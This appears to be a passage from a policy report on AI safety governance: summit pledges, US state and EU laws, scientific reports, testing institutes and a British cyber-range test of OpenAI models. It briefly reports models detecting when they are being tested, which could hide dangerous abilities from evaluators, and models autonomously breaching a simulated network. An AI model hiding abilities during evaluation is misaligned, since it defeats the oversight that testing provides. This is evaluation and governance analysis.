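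The questionnaire could steer developers if it made them fix a problem before they had to describe it. A manager who would otherwise have to leave the section on insider threats blank may start a programme. A single round of answers mainly shows what companies were already doing. To find out how often the questionnaire prompts such changes, researchers could compare a company's answers over several years and ask which changes it made because the form was due.

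### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The name is misleading because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The White House announced the first deadlines two months later, on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against.

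Like the Seoul pledge, the accord has dates and tasks that outsiders can check. It goes further by letting an auditor see records that a company would never publish. Before the December announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI already had large safety teams and had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so the accord may mostly confirm their existing plans. Hiring an auditor could be a bigger change for a company such as xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade in July.

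The accord came out of the US government's own talks with companies, most of which it could regulate if it chose to. That gives the government an advantage over the host of an international summit. A company that disappoints it may have to deal with it later on export licences, public contracts or new rules, whereas disappointing Switzerland, the 2027 host, risks some bad publicity.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

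President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed jointly. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers of frontier models to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul pledge contained no specific promise of this kind, and outsiders know least about models in internal use.

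Governments and companies agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, including cases where a company loses control of an AI system. Governments committed to offer confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

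Other parts are much weaker. Developers promise to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that admits no outside testers could argue that this is its existing arrangement. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing new in countries without such standards. On open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

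The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups on the day of the meeting. A day later, the Dutch version listed nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, but nine companies, because Japan's Sakana AI was missing. Macron gave still higher totals at the Bridgetown summit two weeks later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

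Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussion. Google and Meta do not refuse all pledges, since in December the White House named them among the companies that had agreed to hire auditors. Each may have objected to something in the French text, or cared more about being on Washington's list. The fear of being conspicuously absent did not persuade them to sign in Paris, perhaps because they could stay away together and their own government had not signed.

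CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because companies face no penalty for ignoring the text and, as Stanciuc's report noted, the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Mistral could sign in Paris even though it had missed the Seoul deadline and still had no framework ten months later.

However, the Seoul pledge also had no penalty, and seven companies still published frameworks around its deadline. The Paris Call has neither a penalty nor a deadline, so a company that does nothing can say it is still working on its commitments. A deadline would be much easier to add than a penalty. If the signatories agreed to open their repository by the Geneva summit in June 2027, anyone could check which companies had added their test results.

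## How a conference promise becomes law

A legislature or a funding agency can adopt a promise made at a conference and add a penalty for breaking it. The US government did this in 16 months with the recommendations of a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. Parts of the Seoul pledge now also have legal force in Europe and some American states, although the pledge was only one of several influences on those laws.

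### The Asilomar conference

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another. They called the result recombinant DNA, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider appointing a committee to write safety guidelines.

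About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. Lawyers warned them that they could be sued if an accident harmed someone. The scientists agreed that most research could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would have to wait.

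The NIH committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the recommendations as interim rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so scientists who ignored them could lose their funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

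The conference deserves only part of the credit. The NIH had appointed its committee in October 1974, four months before the scientists met, so the committee would probably have written some rules anyway. But the conference gave it a text that many affected researchers had already accepted, which must have sped up its work.

### What made it work, and what AI lacks

The NIH could set rules without a new law because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its money. Companies that used their own money were outside the rules. Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none. It also helped that few laboratories did this work at first, and that leading scientists had asked for rules and paused their own experiments while they waited.

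AI also has few frontier laboratories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. But no government agency has the influence over them that the NIH had over biologists, because AI developers get their money from investors and customers and have no grant to lose.

Belfield instead suggests that governments let a company accumulate the chips needed for the largest models only if it submits to oversight. This would work much like a condition on a grant, but it depends on whether the governments that control the chip supply, above all the United States, want to use it this way.

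Support for rules is also weaker among AI developers than it was among biologists. A biologist who waited a year risked losing a discovery to a rival, but an AI company that waited could lose much of its business. Anthropic backed California's law on frontier models, while Silicon Valley trade groups opposed it. Because AI development has no single funder, the promises had to go through legislatures, where opponents had time to weaken them.

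### Seoul's promises as legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the work on the safety and security chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show in some other way that it complies.

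The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments, because the state's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own framework.

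New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

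The table compares these laws with the eight items of the Seoul pledge.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million for a first violation |
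| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Yes | Yes, with summaries published by the time of release | Similar to California |
| II. Set thresholds for severe risk | Yes, under the code | Yes, but the company chooses the level | Similar to California |
| III. Reduce risks and prevent theft | Yes | Yes, in the way the company's framework describes | Similar to California |
| IV. Halt a model that is too dangerous | Under the code, if the company judges the risk unacceptable | Only if the company's framework requires it | Similar to California |
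| V. Keep investing in safety | No, apart from keeping the framework up to date | No, apart from a yearly review of the framework | Similar to California |
| VI. Follow the framework and assign responsibility | Yes, under the code | Yes | Similar to California |
| VII. Be open with the public and governments | Mostly with the regulator | With the public, except for redactions | Published frameworks |
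| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | The code also asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The laws also add duties that the Seoul pledge did not contain. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They also may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. California introduced this protection ten months before governments promised something similar in the Paris Call.

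### How much the legal force is worth

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that SB 53 only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because the law doesn't set a safety standard for models, it could reward vague frameworks. A company that promises 40 hours of testing by outside biologists for each model breaks the law if they stop after 30, but the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation if the company had promised only "appropriate" testing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

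Violations of a company's framework may also be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check for them. The attorney general must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and his own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

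A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. The European regulator can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model, so a large developer probably has more to fear from a European investigation. A lawsuit in California could still do more damage than the $1 million fine if it made customers doubt the company's other promises.

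Europe and California differ in who gets to see the frameworks. European disclosures are more detailed but go privately to a government agency, while California's are less detailed but public, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, which the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, put out before the governor had acted on the bill. Mistral, for example, missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, but it signed the EU code and so must give one to the regulator. The code may therefore have made Mistral do what the pledge alone had not, but outsiders cannot easily check.

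### Did Seoul cause the European rules?

The EU's underlying duties do not come from the Seoul summit. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May, the day the summit opened. But the summit could have influenced the code, which the experts began writing that autumn. The Act calls for such codes to take "international approaches" into account, and the Seoul pledge was an obvious example to consult.

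The drafts fit this explanation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compares the pledge with the second draft of the code, in which companies committed to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework", put it into practice and give it to the regulator. The final chapter also calls for companies to decide in advance which risks they would accept, much like item II of the pledge.

Velasco and colleagues wrote in a memo that the summit commitments "provided a platform" on which initiatives such as the EU code had built. Their co-authors included two people who helped write the chapter, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of another. The memo is useful evidence, but the group published it before the code was finished and wanted the summits to continue. They also warned that not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

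When the companies announced their pledge in Seoul, Bengio said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. Five months later he was helping to write such measures. A conference can influence a law this way even if no government consciously copies its text, because the same few experts advise on both.

The drafters could also have taken the idea of a framework from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had theirs before the Seoul summit. The Seoul pledge probably made it easier to ask other companies for frameworks, since some, such as Amazon and Microsoft, had already publicly agreed to write one. The EU would still have had a safety code without the summit, but it might have put less emphasis on company frameworks and thresholds.

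### Did Seoul cause the American laws?

SB 53's backers said they were turning voluntary promises into law. Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said much the same. Neither mentioned a summit. All four companies had also made safety promises to the White House in 2023, so "voluntary commitments" could refer to those promises, the ones made in Seoul, or both.

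The law's wording also leaves it unclear whether legislators drew on the Seoul pledge. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights". That phrase appears twice in the pledge, but the White House had used it in a list of commitments ten months earlier. In September 2025, legislators replaced the bill's original term, "safety and security protocol", with "frontier AI framework". The new term is closer to Seoul's "safety framework", but by then companies had been calling their documents frameworks for nearly two years.

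The strongest evidence against a large role for Seoul is that Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. Its first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*. Later versions required written safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down. California's legislators were therefore already considering stricter duties than the companies later accepted in Seoul.

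Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. He asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 grew out of their report. SB 53 kept much of the earlier bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* found that the principles in the group's draft closely echoed SB 1047. CalMatters reported that Wiener told a hearing SB 53's computing threshold was consistent with the earlier bill's.

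Even Illinois's audit requirement resembles SB 1047 more than the Seoul pledge, which asked companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028, and one version of SB 1047 would have required outside audits from the same year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Other states could also copy California's SB 53 without looking at any conference text. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for them when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

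The Seoul summit probably helped California pass SB 53 indirectly, by changing what companies were already doing. Twelve developers had frameworks by March 2025, up from three before the summit. That September, California's legislators wrote in the bill that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. They would have found this harder to write if only three companies had frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also argue, about frameworks in general, that a company can't easily call a duty unworkable when its competitors already fulfill it.

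The summits also influenced California in another way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the academics' advice to Newsom, based its account of AI's abilities and dangers directly on the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then quoted that report to explain why legislators might have to act before the evidence was complete. Newsom had vetoed the first bill partly for lack of evidence, so this may have mattered more than anything the companies promised in Seoul.

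California would most likely have passed some law on safety frameworks without the Seoul summit, perhaps a little later or after a harder fight. Events in Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit and obtained the pledge together, also suggest that domestic politics matters more than a conference. Britain's new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found a year later that it had not done so. South Korea did pass a general AI law, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes as binding, but its parliament had been debating such bills for years.

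### What the laws leave out

These laws do not cover everyone who signed the Seoul pledge, let alone everyone who builds AI. The EU's rules apply to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. California's law is hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. A Chinese company that sells only in China faces no real risk of enforcement by the EU or California, even if it signed the pledge.

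Smaller developers can also fall outside the American rules. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left those risks to later legislation. As training methods improve, a start-up may be able to match last year's best models with far less computing power and so stay below the threshold.

The promise to halt a dangerous model has fared worst in the United States. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the act closer to California's law.

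Under California's SB 53, a company must halt a model only if its own framework requires it, and the company can rewrite that framework. It must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is a stricter form of the Seoul rule that companies explain their changes. SB 53 had been in force for a month when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and the law did not prevent the change.

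The EU code keeps more of the promise. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Companies still make that judgement themselves, as they did under the Seoul pledge, but the European Commission can now disagree and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

Even the duties that American states have created may not last. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could cancel the rules in California, New York and Illinois with a single act.

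## Scientific reports and testing institutes that came out of the summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for an international scientific report on the dangers of AI, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models. Both projects continued after the summits turned away from safety. The report has appeared in two full editions. On 1 December 2026 the British institute published the results of its hardest test yet of whether AI can break into a company's network.

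### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what the most capable models can do and how dangerous they are. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired work on the resulting International AI Safety Report from the start. An interim version came out days before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit. The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the government's testing institute houses the secretariat.

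More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the panel, and the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

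Governments have no veto over the AI report, because their nominees gave "technical feedback only". A nominee could send evidence that a paragraph on cyberattacks was wrong, but could not strike it out. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report from the UN's climate panel line by line. This is slow and lets reluctant countries soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence would find it hard to dispute it later. The AI report is quicker to write and more independent, but no government has committed itself to the findings. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

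### What the two editions found

Both editions sort the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, while others considered it likely. It also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2026 edition dropped to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

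The 2026 edition described fast but uneven progress. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but AI still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable because models could more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. According to the report, progress through 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

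Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may commit themselves to rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. A scientific report can help by collecting evidence sooner than officials would on their own, but an annual report goes out of date quickly. Two months after the second edition came out, an AI model completed the British institute's simulated attack on a small company network for the first time. Bengio's team had published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, and frequent short updates probably suit this subject better than one long report a year.

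The United States supported the 2025 edition of the report but not the 2026 one, as Chatham House noted. Supporting it would not have required the American government to approve the text or adopt a policy. The report lost little expertise, since many of its writers work at American universities and several American companies reviewed the draft. But the American decision counts against Chatham House's argument that scientist-led forums take some of the politics out of AI and build trust between rivals. China's involvement fits the argument better, since China nominated a panel member and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

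### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in the resolution that also set up the Global Dialogue. The secretary-general chose 40 scientists from an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

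The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel released the report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and it plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel has also started publishing short briefs on single subjects, and it wrote a paper for the Bridgetown summit in November on how models perform in less common languages.

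| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Set up by | Governments at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Scientists | More than 30 writers, advised by nominees of 29 countries and three organisations | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | Risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general |
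| Reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026; first full report due in 2027 |
| Where it presents its findings | At AI summits, by custom | At every Global Dialogue, by mandate |
| US government | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against the appointment of the members |

The two bodies overlap less than their names suggest, partly because Bengio's team narrowed its report to complement the UN's work. Because Bengio chairs both, they are also unlikely to contradict each other by accident, but governments looking for a second opinion may get much the same view from both.

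The *International AI Safety Report* exists mostly because of the Bletchley summit. Britain might have commissioned a review of the science anyway, but without a summit it would have had trouble getting dozens of governments to nominate advisers. The summits probably contributed much less to the creation of the UN panel. Days before the Bletchley summit, the UN had appointed a group of experts to advise the secretary-general on AI, and in 2024 that group recommended a scientific panel. Governments agreed to create one in the Global Digital Compact, which they negotiated at the UN.

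### From evidence to decisions

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of officials using the *International AI Safety Report*, which reached them through the academics who advised Governor Newsom. Two of those academics, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also helped write the 2026 edition. The report's influence may therefore depend as much on its writers, who also bring its evidence to legislators at home, as on the governments that asked for it.

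The UN panel's effect so far is harder to see. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Geneva session had the panel's first report to draw on. But the co-chairs' summary is so general that diplomats could have written it without a scientific report.

The panel has a better opportunity before the second session in May 2027. The co-chairs must get governments to agree on priorities, which will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact that September. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations and structure the meeting. For example, the panel might find that nobody can compare AI accidents across countries because each country records different details. If the co-chairs heard this in January, they could put a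 common reporting format on the agenda, but by May governments will have settled their positions, and the finding would probably be mentioned in a speech without being acted on.

### The British and American institutes

Britain began building a testing team before it planned a summit. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit about six weeks later, and in November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

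The American institute had a more direct link to the summit, because Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London on the day the meeting opened. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Days earlier, however, President Biden had already signed an executive order requiring certain companies to tell the government about the training and testing of models that could threaten national security.

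*The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) credits the summit with spurring governments to act faster, and cites Biden's order as an example. That is possible, since Biden was sending his vice president to the summit and would have wanted her to have something to announce. But the White House had been negotiating safety pledges with companies since the spring, so it would probably have issued some order that winter anyway. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, was also not a neutral observer. He writes that Carnegie staff helped to sketch out the idea of an institute and argued for an international commitment to test models before release, which means that experts were already pressing for both before the ministers met.

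His article also overstates how broad the testing agreement was. He describes a joint commitment by 28 governments, including China's, to test models before release, but the testing plan came from the smaller session that China did not attend.

Companies were slow to give the British institute the early access they had promised. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release.

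In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gave more weight to crime and national security. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept the American institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A new president can easily abandon an earlier government's declaration, but it is harder to close a team of specialists that his own security officials find useful. This may explain why the institute outlasted much of the policy around it.

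### The network and its joint tests

An international network of institutes grew out of the annex on safety science that leaders signed in Seoul. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

Joint tests are meant to make results comparable. If one institute finds that a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests and another finds that it answers a third of them, the developer can cite the more favorable result. In the network's first exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. In a second exercise, which covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise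 covered AI agents.

This work is slow and technical, and it does not require ministers. Developers could use the results directly, for example to strengthen safeguards that are weaker in Telugu. The institutes could do some of the work without asking permission because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model. But developers keep many of the most capable models on their own servers, so the network can test those only through access that individual members have negotiated.

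In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute, the American institute and the network had now all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The new name describes the joint tests accurately, and governments that dislike talk of AI risk probably find it easier to support.

### One test, from access to published result

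AISI's test of two OpenAI models in November 2026 shows what such an institute can do and the limits of its influence. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a small network in April, AISI built harder simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness that AISI had planted for the models to find.

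Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave AISI a version with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. It also tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
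| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models had no human help, and they built or repaired some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Since the safeguards were off, the results show what someone could do with the model after getting round its safeguards or stealing it, but not how often the public version would refuse to help a criminal.

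Even so, the successes are strong evidence, because a model that recognises a test might hide an ability but can't fake breaking into a network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because it might have succeeded with a different set-up or more time.

At the median length of 15.4 hours, 12 runs take 185 hours in total, almost twice the 96 hours in four days, so AISI must have run several at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have taken nearly half of a four-day window. The launch followed within days, so AISI would have had little time to investigate anything unexpected it found on the last day.

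AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April and states that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

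### What followed from the test

The clearest response came from the British government's NCSC, which published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. A hospital or bank that takes this advice will be harder to attack, whichever company's model the attacker uses. This is a benefit of having an institute, but it changes the behaviour of defenders rather than AI developers.

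The effect on OpenAI is less clear. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, so the published report confirmed a decision already made. AISI had finished its runs by then and may have shared the results privately, which could have influenced the rating or the safeguards in the public version. But OpenAI had said before releasing the first Astra model that its own early tests could not rule out the "Critical" level, so it would probably have rated the successor "Critical" without AISI.

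To find out whether the test steered OpenAI, researchers would need to know what the company planned to do on 9 November and what it had changed by the launch. After each evaluation, the institute could publish a short list of the problems it reported and the ones the developer fixed before release. Companies might object to naming a weakness that criminals could still exploit, but the institute could publish only the number of problems reported and fixed, which would not reveal what they were.

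The results may matter more for the next models. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models. If several of them succeed at Zero Energy, ministers will know that the danger comes from more than one developer, and will find it harder to leave the response to one developer's own framework.

### Are the institutes the summits' strongest legacy?

Velasco and colleagues list the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements. De Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, now runs AISI, so he knows the subject well but has an interest in the answer.

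The British institute is the weakest evidence of the summits' influence, because Britain already had a taskforce at work and would very likely have had a testing body by 2024 anyway. The summit gave the institute a permanent name, international attention and companies' early promise of access. The American institute might have opened later, or as a smaller programme, without a summit to announce it at.

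The summits probably made more difference in countries that had no such plans. Japan opened an institute in February 2024. South Korea's president promised one at the Seoul summit, and it opened that November. A government with no frontier developer has less reason to set up a testing team on its own, but a small team is more useful when it can learn from a network of colleagues. Of all this work, the network most clearly needed an international meeting, because no country could have created it alone.

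Developers still mostly determine what an institute can do with their models. As Ritchie and colleagues describe, Britain set up its institute, AISI, to monitor risks but chose not to regulate frontier model development. AISI therefore has to ask for access, and it cannot stop a release if it finds problems. The American scheme of June 2026 is voluntary too. The EU is the main exception, because its regulator has legal power to test models.

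Companies have reasons to cooperate with the testing institutes. An institute can draw on secret knowledge of how foreign spies attack networks, which a developer cannot buy, and its tests may find a problem before customers do. OpenAI even gave testers a model without its safeguards, which suggests that it trusted them.

But this kind of trust can also make an institute cautious. Suppose an institute finds a serious flaw in a model three days before its launch, and the company asks it to publish the report a month later. If the institute refuses, it may not see the company's next model until the public does, so it has a good reason to agree. Outsiders would never know it had faced the choice. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure without giving the institute any power to block a release.

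The scientific report is more clearly a product of the summits than the institutes are, because nobody had started it before Bletchley Park and it needed many governments to take part. The institutes are closer to the important decisions. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before millions of people could use it, when OpenAI could still have chosen to change the release in response to a bad result.

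## Talks between the United States and China

The international network of testing institutes started without China, and the United States stopped supporting the scientific report. These absences matter most because the two countries together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these agreements calls for companies to build or test models differently.

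### Why these two can make or break an agreement

If the United States and China both required developers to test whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, the rule would cover almost every frontier developer in the world. If every other government adopted the rule without them, it would apply to American and Chinese companies only when they sold in those other countries, as the EU's rules do in its market.

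It is hard for either country to restrict AI first, because companies in each can argue that competitors in the other will use the delay to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. As long as officials think this way, each government can in effect block restraint by the other by declining to join in.

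However, the two presidents' signatures would not be enough to carry out an agreement. R. David Edelman, who takes part in a long-running unofficial dialogue on the subject, told Brookings that AI differs from nuclear weapons because the private sector invented it and no state has a monopoly on it. The US government would have to turn a promise to China into rules for American companies, and its current scheme for early access to new models is voluntary. The Chinese government can put pressure on its companies more directly, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded.

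### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round of talks while Biden was president.

Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House and now works at Brookings, calls the meeting "shambolic". He blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve. Better preparation could have fixed that, but it probably could not have resolved the underlying dispute over chips.

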